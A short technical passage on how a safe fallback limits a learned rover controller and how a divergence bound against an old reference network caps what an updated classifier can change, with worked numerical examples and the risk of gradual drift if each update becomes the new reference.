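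The fallback's abilities also limit what the learner may do. A learned controller might be able to steer around an obstacle at top speed, but the rule forbids this wherever the rover could no longer brake in time. To permit the manoeuvre, engineers would have to prove that a fallback that can steer is safe.

For predictions, the old network sets the limit even where it was wrong. The floor under each class also puts a ceiling on the others, because the probabilities add up to 1:

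p_new(c) ≤ 1 − e^(−H) · (1 − p_old(c)).

Suppose the old network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.90 and the right class 0.05. With H = 0.1, the wrong class keeps at least 0.81 and the right one can't exceed 0.14, so no update can correct the answer. With H = 1, the right class could reach 0.65, but a correct answer could lose just as much probability. Without the label, the checker can't determine whether the old answer was right or wrong.

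Engineers could get around the ceiling by making each accepted version the new reference, but this would allow the gradual decline that the FDA's comparison with the original device is meant to catch. With H = 0.1, ten updates could lower the network's output for a correct class from 0.90 to 0.33. Engineers therefore need new evidence that the updated network is better, such as a test on labelled data, before they make it the reference.
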